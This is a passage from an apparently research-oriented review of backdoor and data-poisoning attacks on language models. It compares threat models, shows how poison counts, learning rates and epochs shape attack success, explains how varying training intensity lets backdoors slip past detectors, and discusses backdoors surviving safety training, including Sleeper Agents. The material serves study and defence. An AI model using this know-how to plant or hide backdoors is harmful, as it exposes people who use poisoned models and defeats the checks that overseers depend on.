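The setting also covers two different attackers. Cui and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a whole dataset and so decides what share of it is poisoned. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of examples, and mention that someone could infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data. That attacker doesn't decide how much clean data surrounds the poisoned examples. For published datasets, Cui and colleagues recommend testing several poisoning rates and stating whether the poisoned examples keep their correct labels.

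### Releasing a pretrained model

An attacker who releases a pretrained model makes all four choices for the first round of training, but the victim makes all four for the second. Kurita and colleagues write the attacker's problem as finding weights θ that minimise:

L(FT(θ))

Here FT is the victim's fine-tuning, and L is a penalty that is lower when the fine-tuned model gives triggered inputs the target label. The attacker picks θ but not FT, so the ASR has to be measured after the victim's fine-tuning. A model could have an ASR of 100% at release and lose the backdoor as soon as someone fine-tunes it. Conversely, the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user's fine-tuning.

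Kurita and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge of the victim's data. With "full data knowledge", the attacker has the exact dataset the victim will use. With "domain shift", the attacker has only a different dataset for a similar task. In both cases the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning rate or optimiser, though the victim in the main tests used standard published settings for BERT.

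The table gives the label flip rate for three methods, with clean performance in brackets. The first method is ordinary training on poisoned data. RIPPLe also penalises changes that conflict with the fine-tuning to come, and RIPPLES adds a different starting point for the trigger words. Clean performance is accuracy for sentiment. For the other tasks it is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over the classes.

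| Task and attacker's data | Unpoisoned model | Ordinary poisoned training | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, victim's dataset | 4.2% (92.9) | 100% (91.5) | 100% (93.1) | 100% (92.3) |
| Sentiment, IMDb reviews | 4.2% (92.9) | 14.5% (83.1) | 99.8% (92.7) | 100% (92.2) |
| Toxicity, victim's dataset | 7.3% (80.2) | 99.2% (78.3) | 100% (79.3) | 100% (79.3) |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 7.3% (80.2) | 74.2% (81.2) | 80.4% (79.4) | 96.7% (80.7) |
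| Spam, victim's dataset | 0.4% (99.0) | 97.1% (41.0) | 0.4% (98.8) | 57.8% (98.8) |
| Spam, Lingspam emails | 0.4% (99.0) | 97.3% (41.0) | 24.5% (68.1) | 60.5% (68.8) |

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's data has to train on a substitute, and the result can depend heavily on which one they choose. In the sentiment test, ordinary poisoned training was much less effective with IMDb than with the victim's own data, but it flipped 100% of the labels with Yelp or Amazon reviews. This is odd, because IMDb and the victim's dataset both consist of film reviews. Testing only one substitute dataset could therefore give almost any result.

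On sentiment, RIPPLES flipped 100% of labels whether the attacker used the victim's data or any of the substitutes, probably because the test was too easy to show a difference. When the victim used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, RIPPLES flipped 63.1% of labels with the victim's data and between 50.0% and 55.8% with the substitutes.

The spam results show why the flip rate should be read alongside the clean score. RIPPLES flipped slightly more labels with the substitute data than with the victim's own (60.5% against 57.8%), but the model's clean score fell from 98.8 to 68.8, and most victims would reject such a model. Ordinary poisoned training had the highest flip rate on spam, about 97%, but its clean score was 41.0, so the model may have been calling most emails "not spam" whether or not they contained the trigger.

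Cui and colleagues classify Kurita and colleagues' attack as an attack on released fine-tuned models, because the attacker trains for a known task. In Cui and colleagues' scenario for pretrained models, the attacker has only plain text and no task data. For this scenario, they recommend testing the attack on several tasks after clean fine-tuning.

### When the victim's seed picks the label

Zhang and colleagues' *Red Alarm* attack works without task data. It links each trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a label, so the label a trigger produces can change with the victim's random seed.

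Zhang and colleagues find out which label a trigger produces by giving the fine-tuned model an input that contains only the trigger. An attacker who can't query the fine-tuned model this way would get the desired label in only about half of the runs on a two-class task, even if every trigger had an ASR of 99% for the label it produces.

An attacker who can't choose which label a trigger produces can improve the odds of getting the label they want by planting six triggers. If each trigger is equally likely to produce either of two labels, independently of the others, the chance that none produces the attacker's label is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. With ten labels, it is (9/10)⁶, or 53%. However, the triggers aren't always independent. In an image network with batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, all six triggers produced the same label on two of the three datasets.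 On those two, the attacker couldn't get the other label, however high the attack success rate (ASR) was for the first.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with five seeds. For BERT, with one trigger in each input, the mean and standard deviation over those runs were:

| Task | Target label | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive | 99.98% ± 0.04 |
| Sentiment | Negative | 93.05% ± 13.69 |
| Toxicity | Toxic | 99.87% ± 0.19 |
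| Toxicity | Not toxic | 91.92% ± 16.17 |
| Spam | Spam | 99.16% ± 1.17 |
| Spam | Not spam | 92.48% ± 14.46 |

The means match the headline results for BERT, so those results seem to be averages over the runs rather than the best run. The large standard deviations suggest an occasional bad run. For example, four runs at 100% and one at about 60% would give the mean of 91.92% and standard deviation of 16.17. Someone trying to get past a filter would want the labels "not toxic" and "not spam", so the weaker results matter more.

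*BadPre* (2021), another attack on pretrained models for unknown tasks, avoids the question of labels by measuring the drop in performance. It tests ten tasks, including some without a simple class label, such as finding names in text. A drop in performance isn't comparable with an ASR. Suppose a two-class model is 91% accurate on balanced data and a trigger makes it answer "positive" every time. The ASR for "positive" is 100%, but accuracy falls only to 50%, a drop of 41 points.

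### Releasing the finished model

An attacker who fine-tunes and publishes a model chooses the data, loss, hyperparameters and stopping point. *SilentCall* (2026) studies this kind of attack on models that issue commands to software tools. In its threat model, the attacker uploads weights or a LoRA adapter to a public repository, and victims choose models by benchmark score without inspecting the weights.

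An attacker who trains and publishes the model can measure its ASR before release, and can keep training or start again until it is high enough. An ASR of 100% is therefore a poor measure of how hard the backdoor was to plant. Suppose nine out of ten training runs fail completely and the tenth reaches 100%. The attacker publishes the tenth model, so everyone who downloads it gets a model with an ASR of 100%. If the attacker could only supply data and the victim trained once, with the same success rate across runs, the expected ASR would be 10%. The number of failed runs and the computing time are better measures of difficulty.

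The poisoning rate also matters less when the attacker publishes the model. *SilentCall* makes one harmless and one poisoned example from each of about 9,000 conversations, so half of its training data is poisoned. Kurita and colleagues also added triggers to half of the examples in their poisoning data. A person contributing to someone else's dataset could rarely supply half of it, but a publisher can use any rate because nobody else sees the data.

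An ASR measured on the published model applies only to people who use it unchanged, and some users will fine-tune it again first. Cui and colleagues recommend testing the model with and without this extra fine-tuning, and using different datasets from the same domain for the poisoning and the later clean fine-tuning. They found that ASR depends heavily on the size of the clean dataset and the length of the test texts, and they suspect that earlier studies overestimated how well their attacks work. Users can also change a model without training it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor after a user merges it with harmless ones.

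### Giving up some success to avoid detection

An attacker with full control may not want the highest possible ASR. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether changing the intensity of training makes a backdoor harder to detect. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned classifier, and a practitioner who doesn't know the trigger checks it before use.

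They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, on film-review sentiment and on hate speech. For each dataset they used three types of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual grammatical structure) and three intensities of training:

- Moderate training used 3% poison and stopped when the ASR reached 70%.
- Aggressive training used the same amount of poison but five times the learning rate, and continued for 200 epochs.
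- Conservative training used 0.5% poison and half the moderate learning rate, and also stopped at an ASR of 70%.

Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a piece of text that makes the model give the same label to every input. The third, Meta Classifier, uses statistics of the model's weights, such as the average and spread in each layer. Yan and colleagues trained it on 80 models and tuned it on another 20. Half of these 100 models contained backdoors.

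On an existing benchmark of 140 sentiment models from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and Meta Classifier each detected 69%. Meta Classifier correctly classified all of the clean models, PICCOLO 96% and DBS 83%.

The detectors performed much less consistently on the new models. On hate speech, changing the training intensity lowered Meta Classifier's detection accuracy from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO detected almost none of the sentiment models even with moderate training. Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, aggressive and conservative training each made detection harder than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. Aggressive training worked better against DBS and Meta Classifier, and conservative training against PICCOLO.

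A count of 12 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it looks. If intensity made no difference and there were no ties, a count of 12 or more would occur about one time in eight. The comparisons also overlap, because the three detectors examined the same models. On the other hand, PICCOLO's detection rate on sentiment was already close to zero, so it could hardly fall. The drop from 100% to 0% and Yan and colleagues' explanation for the failures are both more convincing than the count.

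For one sentence trigger examined closely, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training and about 0.6 after moderate training. A detector that searches for text with a low loss could therefore test the true trigger in the conservatively trained model and still not flag it. After aggressive training, the model responded so specifically to the exact trigger that nearby text gave the search almost no guidance. Aggressive training also moved the weights far from those of the models used to train Meta Classifier.

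The usual two metrics would have shown almost none of this. Average clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% for every combination of dataset, trigger and training intensity. ASR was 74% to 91% after conservative training, 75% to 98% after moderate training and 75% to 100% after aggressive training. For the sentence trigger on sentiment, conservative training lowered ASR from 90% to 74%. That attack would rank lower in a table sorted by ASR, but an attacker might well accept a lower ASR for a better chance of passing inspection.

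Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities when building detectors. The clean models would need the same variety, or a detector could learn to flag aggressive training itself. Their study covers only classification tasks on one small model. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports highly effective detection for larger language models used as classifiers, even when the defender has no training data, no clean models and no knowledge of the trigger. Because the attacker chooses how intensively to train, detection rates like these are most informative when researchers break them down by training intensity.

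### Using a provider's fine-tuning service

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads the data, and the provider picks the loss, runs the training and keeps the weights. Providers typically let the customer set only a few hyperparameters, such as the number of epochs. The attacker may be the customer, who controls the whole dataset and can try again after seeing the result. The attacker may also be someone who slipped a few examples into an honest customer's data, which gives them no more control than supplying data would in any other setting.

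The provider can also reject the data or disable the finished model, as OpenAI did to some of the models in Bowen and colleagues' study. If a paper calculates ASR only on the models that remain available, the figure leaves out this obstacle:

overall success rate = share of submissions that pass the provider's checks × average ASR of the resulting models

If 4 out of 10 submissions pass and the resulting models have an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95%, the overall success rate is 38%. A customer may do much better than 38% by resubmitting freely, unless the provider closes their account after the first rejection.

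*The 'Sure' Trap* reports that the number of poisoned examples has similar effects on open-weight and closed-weight models. With a closed model, though, outsiders can't check whether the provider's fine-tuning procedure changed between two experiments. Researchers can reduce this risk by fine-tuning the clean and poisoned models through the service at about the same time.

### Comparing results across settings

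Results for an attacker who can only supply data can carry over to one with full control, who could use the same data, train the model in the same way and publish it. Cui and colleagues make a similar point when they note that dataset attacks can also produce poisoned models for release. But an ASR of 100% from an attacker with full control doesn't show that the same poison would work in a training run the attacker doesn't control.

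| Setting | What the attacker controls | Knowledge assumed | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies some training data | The content of some examples | The task, but not the victim's model or training settings | Other data-only attacks with the same amount of poison, labelling rule and victim training |
| Releases a pretrained model | All of the first round of training and none of the victim's fine-tuning | Anything from no task data to the victim's exact dataset | Attacks with the same knowledge, measured on the same tasks after the same clean fine-tuning |
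| Releases a finished model | Data, loss, hyperparameters and stopping point | The task, and often the training data | Other released models, on training cost and detection as well as ASR and clean accuracy |
| Uses a provider's service | The whole uploaded dataset and a few hyperparameters if the attacker is the customer, otherwise some examples | The options the provider offers, but not the weights or the full procedure | Attacks on the same model and service at about the same time, with rejected submissions counted |

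## How do the amount of poison and the fine-tuning settings change the result?

A hundred poisoned examples are 10% of a dataset of 1,000 and 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000. If the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the poisoning rate, a developer can weaken the attack by adding clean data, and attackers need more poisoned examples as datasets grow. If ASR depends on the number of poisoned examples, the same hundred are about equally dangerous in both datasets.

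If a study keeps its dataset at one size, the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples rise together, so their effects can't be separated. Many studies have done this and reported only the rate. The rates they chose also reflect who is assumed to control the training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers mostly use 5% or less, on the assumption that an outsider who poisons more would alert the model's builder.

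### The same count in larger datasets

Souly and colleagues varied the amounts of clean data and poison separately. In their main pretraining experiments, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and used three seeds for each combination, which made 72 models.

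Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, as measured by the rise in perplexity, when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The number needed for this behaviour is therefore between 100 and 250. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor started working after about the same number of poisoned documents. Most of the comparisons changed the model's size and the amount of clean text together, so only the runs that halved or doubled the clean text show its effect alone, over a fourfold range.

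In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, ASR was similar whenever the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. They also gave ten fully poisoned batches to versions of the model that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. With the learning rate held constant, ASR was high after four poisoned batches in all three cases.

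The fine-tuning experiments are closer to most poisoning studies. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with the poison randomly mixed in. They trained five models for each combination of dataset size and poison count and highlighted the median. The number of poisoned examples affected the attack's success far more than the amount of clean data did. For instance, one model trained on 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests.

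The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. When the attack aimed to make the model switch to German, ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. These results come from two or three runs per point, but many points at the largest dataset size had only one run.

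Souly and colleagues also searched for formulas that fit their results. For the switch to German, with k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they found:

ASR = (2/n)^(r^k)

Here r is a constant, which they give as 0.9. Solving for k gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen ASR:

k = ln[ln(n/2) ÷ ln(1/ASR)] ÷ ln(1/r)

The dataset size n has little influence because it appears inside two logarithms. Increasing it from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises k by only about 5. The value of r is probably rounded. With r = 0.9, the formula predicts an ASR of 80% at 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, well below the 50 or more needed in the experiments. With r = 0.95, it predicts that 65 are needed, and a dataset a hundred times larger raises that number by about 11. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well and that small changes to the data could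 produce a different formula.

In the Llama experiment, every dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of untriggered harmful requests, so only the number of harmless instructions varied independently. The results show that harmless instructions don't dilute the poison much, but the experiment didn't test the effect of adding thousands of extra refusals. The German experiment avoids this limitation because its clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers, which directly contradict the backdoor's behaviour apart from the trigger.

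The median can also hide failures. If one training run in five fails to learn the backdoor on average, the median of five runs will still be a successful run about 94% of the time.

### Why the count might matter

During training, the model's weights change once per batch, and each change is called a gradient step. Ten poisoned examples in one batch affect only one step, but spread across ten batches they affect ten. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

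In tests on Pythia, Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in each poisoned batch and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. But the model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them, which would be expected if the number of poisoned steps matters as well as the number of examples. They present this explanation as a hypothesis for further work. They add that the effect appeared only with many poisoned examples per batch, which they think is unlikely in a real attack.

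The Llama experiments don't settle whether the backdoor's strength depends on the number of poisoned examples or the number of training steps that contain them. With 32 examples per batch, a dataset of 1,000 takes about 31 steps, and 100 randomly placed poisoned examples will affect nearly all of them. In a dataset of 100,000, the same 100 examples will affect about 98 different steps. If only the number of poisoned steps mattered, the backdoor should be stronger with the larger dataset. The extra clean data may cancel that advantage, or 100 examples may be enough to bring ASR close to its maximum in both cases. The German experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo can't settle the question either, because they used a batch size of one, so each poisoned example was its own step.

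### A backdoor that needed at least 750 examples

*SilentCall* made a similar comparison for its tool-using model. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a malicious command alongside the one the user wanted. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with LoRA 161 times, each time using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. It counted the backdoor as installed if ASR reached 90%.

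No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples passed that mark, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. The study concludes that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and that a larger clean dataset offers no protection.

The first conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The backdoor was installed in 0 of 18 runs with less than 15% poison, 22 of 48 with 25% to 35%, and 17 of 20 with 55% to 65%. The study points to a dip at 35% to 45%, where 6 of 17 runs succeeded, but a dip that small could easily be chance. The count and share of poison mostly rose together, because the amount of poison varied 127-fold and the amount of clean data only fourfold. The absence of any success below a count of 750 is better evidence that the count matters. The fourfold range of clean data is much weaker evidence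 about dilution than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range. Every run also lasted two epochs, so the runs with more clean data had more training steps.

Clean data did have a large effect on false activation, which means issuing the malicious command without the trigger. The table covers the 63 runs in which the backdoor was installed.

| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor installed | Runs with at most 2% false activation | Median false activation |
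|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The poisoning rate therefore matters more for behavior on ordinary requests than for attack success rate (ASR). A model that misbehaves on 94% of ordinary requests has a near-perfect ASR, but it doesn't have a backdoor because it misbehaves with or without the trigger.

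This backdoor needed at least 750 examples, while GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch language from fewer than 100. The gap is hard to explain because the studies differ in the model, behaviour, trigger and training method. *SilentCall* tested only one model size and one attack, and Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. The number of poisoned examples needed may stay nearly constant as the dataset grows and still vary at least tenfold between behaviours.

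### Learning rate, order and epochs

The learning rate can matter more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues raised OpenAI's learning rate multiplier from 1 to 16 in the German experiments with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% fell from 90 to 20. With 10,000 examples, Llama also tended to need more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

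Souly and colleagues also tested putting all the poison at the beginning or end of Llama's fine-tuning. Mixing it randomly through the data worked best. Poison at the end was similarly effective if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, while the effect of poison at the beginning had mostly faded by the time training finished. With only 20 poisoned examples, though, poison at the beginning worked better than poison at the end. They have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that fine-tuning on harmless data first makes the backdoor harder to learn. One result supports this: poison at the end took fewer examples to work when less harmless data came before it.

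The effect of the order of the training examples also depends on the learning rate. Many training runs lower the rate gradually, so the last steps barely change the weights. When Souly and colleagues did this, randomly mixed poison worked about as well as before, but poison placed at the end of training became ineffective. An attacker who can choose where the poisoned examples go therefore needs to know the victim's learning rate schedule.

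More epochs expose the model to each poisoned example more often. Wan and colleagues tracked models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters during training. They found that the largest changes in poisoned behaviour came after three to six epochs, and suggested stopping training early as a possible defence. Two studies using identical data could therefore report a weak attack after one epoch and a strong one after ten.

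For this reason it helps to report the number of exposures as well as the poison count:

exposures = poison count × epochs

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* needed only 25 poisoned examples to reach an ASR of 100% on a small classifier. But it trained for a fixed 200 steps with 16 examples each, or 3,200 examples in total, on a dataset of 571. The model therefore saw each example between five and six times, and the 25 poisoned examples gave about 140 exposures. Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments used four times as many poisoned examples but had fewer exposures, because the model saw each of the 100 examples once. Comparing exposures is also imperfect, since seeing one example five times may teach a model less than seeing five different ones.

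The fixed number of steps would also confound a test of dilution. If the researcher doubled the clean data without adding steps, the model would train on each poisoned example about half as often. ASR could then fall because the model trained on the poison fewer times, even if the clean data had no effect of its own.

### Adapters and model size

A LoRA adapter is small, so it might have less room for a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested this by changing the rank, r in the LoRA formula, while keeping the number of poisoned examples at 25. At rank 8, the mean ASR over three seeds was 52.8%. It was 100% at ranks 16 and 32, although the rank-16 figure comes from one seed. Clean accuracy stayed at about 96% throughout, so the smaller adapter still had enough capacity for the ordinary task.

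This doesn't compare adapter fine-tuning with full fine-tuning, which usually needs a different learning rate. A fair test would first tune both methods on clean data, then give them the same poison. Souly and colleagues mention adapter fine-tuning as one possible reason GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poison than Llama, but OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, and the models and learning rates may also differ.

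The evidence on model size is mixed. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. However, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that larger models in the same study were more robust to a different attack that aimed to insert a universal backdoor. It also cites work on preference tuning that found no substantial difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

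Bowen and colleagues later made a broader comparison with their 24 open models. In most model families, larger models learned more harmful behaviour from the same data, but in Gemma-2 the smaller models learned more. They found no strong evidence that the effect of size weakened at lower poisoning rates. Because their datasets were all the same size, the result can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of the poisoning rate.

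Souly and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible. Larger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples, but developers also train them on more clean data, which may weaken the poison slightly. If these effects roughly cancel out, the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same as models grow. Souly and colleagues didn't measure the two effects separately across the full range of model sizes.

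Newer results make any general rule about size look doubtful. On Qwen 2.5 classifiers, five poisoned examples gave an ASR of 58% with 7 billion parameters and 0% with 1.5 billion, which supports the idea that larger models are easier to poison. But *ToxScreen* (2026), which planted several types of backdoor in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, found no consistent pattern:

- Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests reached an ASR of 72% to 82% at 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, but were weak at 4 billion or less. The 8B and 12B models also complied with 23% to 45% of these requests without the trigger.
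- Backdoors that cause misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and well at 7, 12 and 70 billion. On Llama-3.1-8B, ASR was only 2% to 15%.
- Backdoors that change the sentiment of the output worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

Llama-3.1-8B was the model most resistant to misclassification but also the most susceptible to harmful compliance, which a single ranking of models by how easy they are to poison would not show.

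### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows ASR at a series of poison counts or rates, with everything else held constant. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* gives an unusually detailed curve for its 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, using three seeds for each dose in the table and 60 triggered test inputs per model.

| Poison count | Mean ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
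| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 points |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

ASR reaches 50% at about 18 or 19 poisoned examples and 90% at about 23. The apparent drop at 22 is well within the variation between seeds. The detailed curve shows a steep rise, where the study's one-seed sweep had suggested a sudden jump. Results vary most between seeds in the middle of the curve.

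Two attacks can change places along such a curve. These figures are invented:

| Poison count | ASR of attack A | ASR of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 35% |
| 25 | 30% | 60% |
| 50 | 90% | 75% |
| 100 | 98% | 82% |
| 400 | 99% | 98% |

An experiment with only 25 poisoned examples would show B to be twice as effective as A. One with 50 would show A to be more effective, and one with 400 would show no difference. By interpolation, B needs about 19 examples to reach 50% and A needs about 33. But A needs only 50 to reach 90%, while B needs about 250. B therefore suits an attacker who can add just a few examples and can tolerate failures, and A suits one who needs reliability.

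Ties at high doses are common in published results. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) compared ten attacks on BERT over a range of poisoning rates, with and without an extra training loss that strengthens the backdoor. With the extra loss, several attacks reached almost 100% ASR at every rate, so those results don't show which of them is stronger. In the rank experiment, 25 poisoned examples likewise gave an ASR of 100% at both rank 16 and rank 32, so any benefit from doubling the rank couldn't have shown up. A test with 15 or 20 poisoned examples might have separated the two ranks. Low doses can reveal a large gap, as they did between BppAttack and BadNets in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*.

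To draw a useful curve, a researcher needs to run a rough sweep to find where ASR starts to rise, then test several doses in that range with several seeds each. It is best to show every run, because the usual summaries can disagree. In one *SilentCall* setting with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four seeds gave ASRs of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The mean is about 78%, the median is 94%, and two of the four runs passed 90%. With only four runs, the true chance of passing could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The victim could not have spotted the failed run from the training loss, which was almost the same for all four.

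If the researcher also reports the dataset size and the number of epochs, a reader can redraw the curve against the number of poisoned examples, the poisoning rate or the number of exposures.

### Success after later training

Researchers usually measure ASR right after poisoning, but it may be much lower at deployment because further training can weaken the backdoor before anyone uses the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning, so an attack that started at 100% ASR would end up at 30% to 50%.

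Results for randomly mixed poison measure a backdoor that has had little time to fade. If 100 poisoned examples are scattered through 100,000, the last one comes on average about 1,000 examples before training ends, or about 30 steps at a batch size of 32.

Souly and colleagues measured how backdoors fade when training continues on clean data. In the Pythia run with five poisoned steps near the end, ASR fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and the attack still partly worked after the last 995 clean steps. In another experiment, they took three models with an ASR of almost 100%, each poisoned with a different mixture, and trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so the ranking by persistence depended on when they measured it. With only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion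 about which kind of mixture produces the most persistent backdoor.

Clean fine-tuning removed the Llama backdoor more thoroughly. When the model saw all the poisoned examples before the clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples it had seen. That is about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size of 32, although one of the paper's captions gives 32,000.

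Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour can weaken a backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues took two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples brought ASR below 30%, though not to zero. On Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero, with or without ordinary instruction tuning beforehand. The researchers used this fine-tuning as a stand-in for safety training, and it helped that they knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who doesn't know the target output might not include the right examples.

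The best-known evidence that backdoors can persist is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), which is unrelated to the image attack with a similar name. According to Souly and colleagues, it fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have two types of backdoor, which survived standard safety training. The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models. The models tested are now old, and the attackers controlled the whole fine-tuning process, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor from a few hundred poisoned pretraining documents would last as long.

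Results from other studies also differ on whether backdoors survive further training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a backdoor from instruction tuning that kept a high ASR after further fine-tuning on other datasets. Souly and colleagues cite work on pretraining in which a gibberish backdoor survived later training but most backdoors for harmful compliance did not. One plausible reason is that safety training directly opposes harmful compliance but includes no examples that address gibberish after a trigger.

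A paper should state how much training, and what kind, came between the last poisoned example and the test. If the threat model includes later fine-tuning, the relevant attack success rate is the one measured after it, so a backdoor that falls from 90% to 80% is more dangerous than one that falls from 100% to 40%. The user's choice of fine-tuning method can also change that rate. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* found that fine-tuning on several tasks in turn helped to preserve the backdoor, particularly with techniques meant to stop the model from forgetting earlier tasks.

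## Which controls show that the poison caused the behaviour?

A model can produce the attacker's target output on a triggered input for reasons other than poison. It may have done so before fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning may have changed its behaviour, or the trigger may disrupt any model's output, poisoned or not. To test for these causes, researchers run controls in which they remove the poison or the trigger, keep everything else the same, and count how often the target output still appears. If a poisoned model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% and a control scores 80%, the poison may explain only a small part of the 95%.

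### The original model on triggered inputs

The control that takes the least work is to test the original model on the triggered inputs before any fine-tuning. This shows whether the model already gave the target output. Souly and colleagues did something similar by keeping only the harmful questions that Llama refused before it was poisoned.

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, used the original model as their baseline. The attacker publishes a language model that users prompt with a few solved examples of a task, such as sentiment classification. Every backdoored model had a higher attack success rate than the original. But the fine-tuning data also included ordinary examples of the task, and nearly all the backdoored models became more accurate on clean inputs. Comparing them with the original model therefore doesn't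 separate the effect of the poison from the effect of training on the task.

Using a baseline model without fine-tuning probably made the attack look weaker than it was. Such a model makes many mistakes, and some of them happen to match the attacker's label. Clean fine-tuning would have removed some of these mistakes, lowering the baseline. For a backdoor that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests, the same choice of baseline is likely to make the attack look stronger than it is, because harmless fine-tuning can also make a model more compliant.

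### A clean fine-tuned model on triggered inputs

One control is a clean model, fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. Testing it on the same triggered inputs shows whether fine-tuning alone produced the behaviour, and whether the trigger misleads even a model that was never trained to respond to it. The clean model needs the same starting weights, harmless data, number of steps and settings as the poisoned one. Training several of each is better, because attack success rate (ASR) can vary a lot between runs.

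Some studies train a clean model but never test it on inputs containing the trigger. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) measure how often the poisoned model agrees with a clean reference model on ordinary inputs. This is stricter than comparing accuracy, because two classifiers with 91% accuracy can still disagree on up to 18% of inputs. But their formula for attack success doesn't include the clean model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* does score its clean models on every set of triggered tasks.

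A clean model's ASR can be well above zero. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), a study of image classifiers, the triggers gave an ASR of up to 45.65% on a clean model and up to 98.98% after poisoning. Both figures are maximums across a series of tests, so they may come from different settings. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about images, reports clean-model scores of 43.33%, 0.67%, 1.67% and 2.00% for different types of trigger. The 43.33% probably belongs to a plain picture of the thing the attacker wants the model to mention, which a working model should describe anyway.

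### Triggers that worked on clean models

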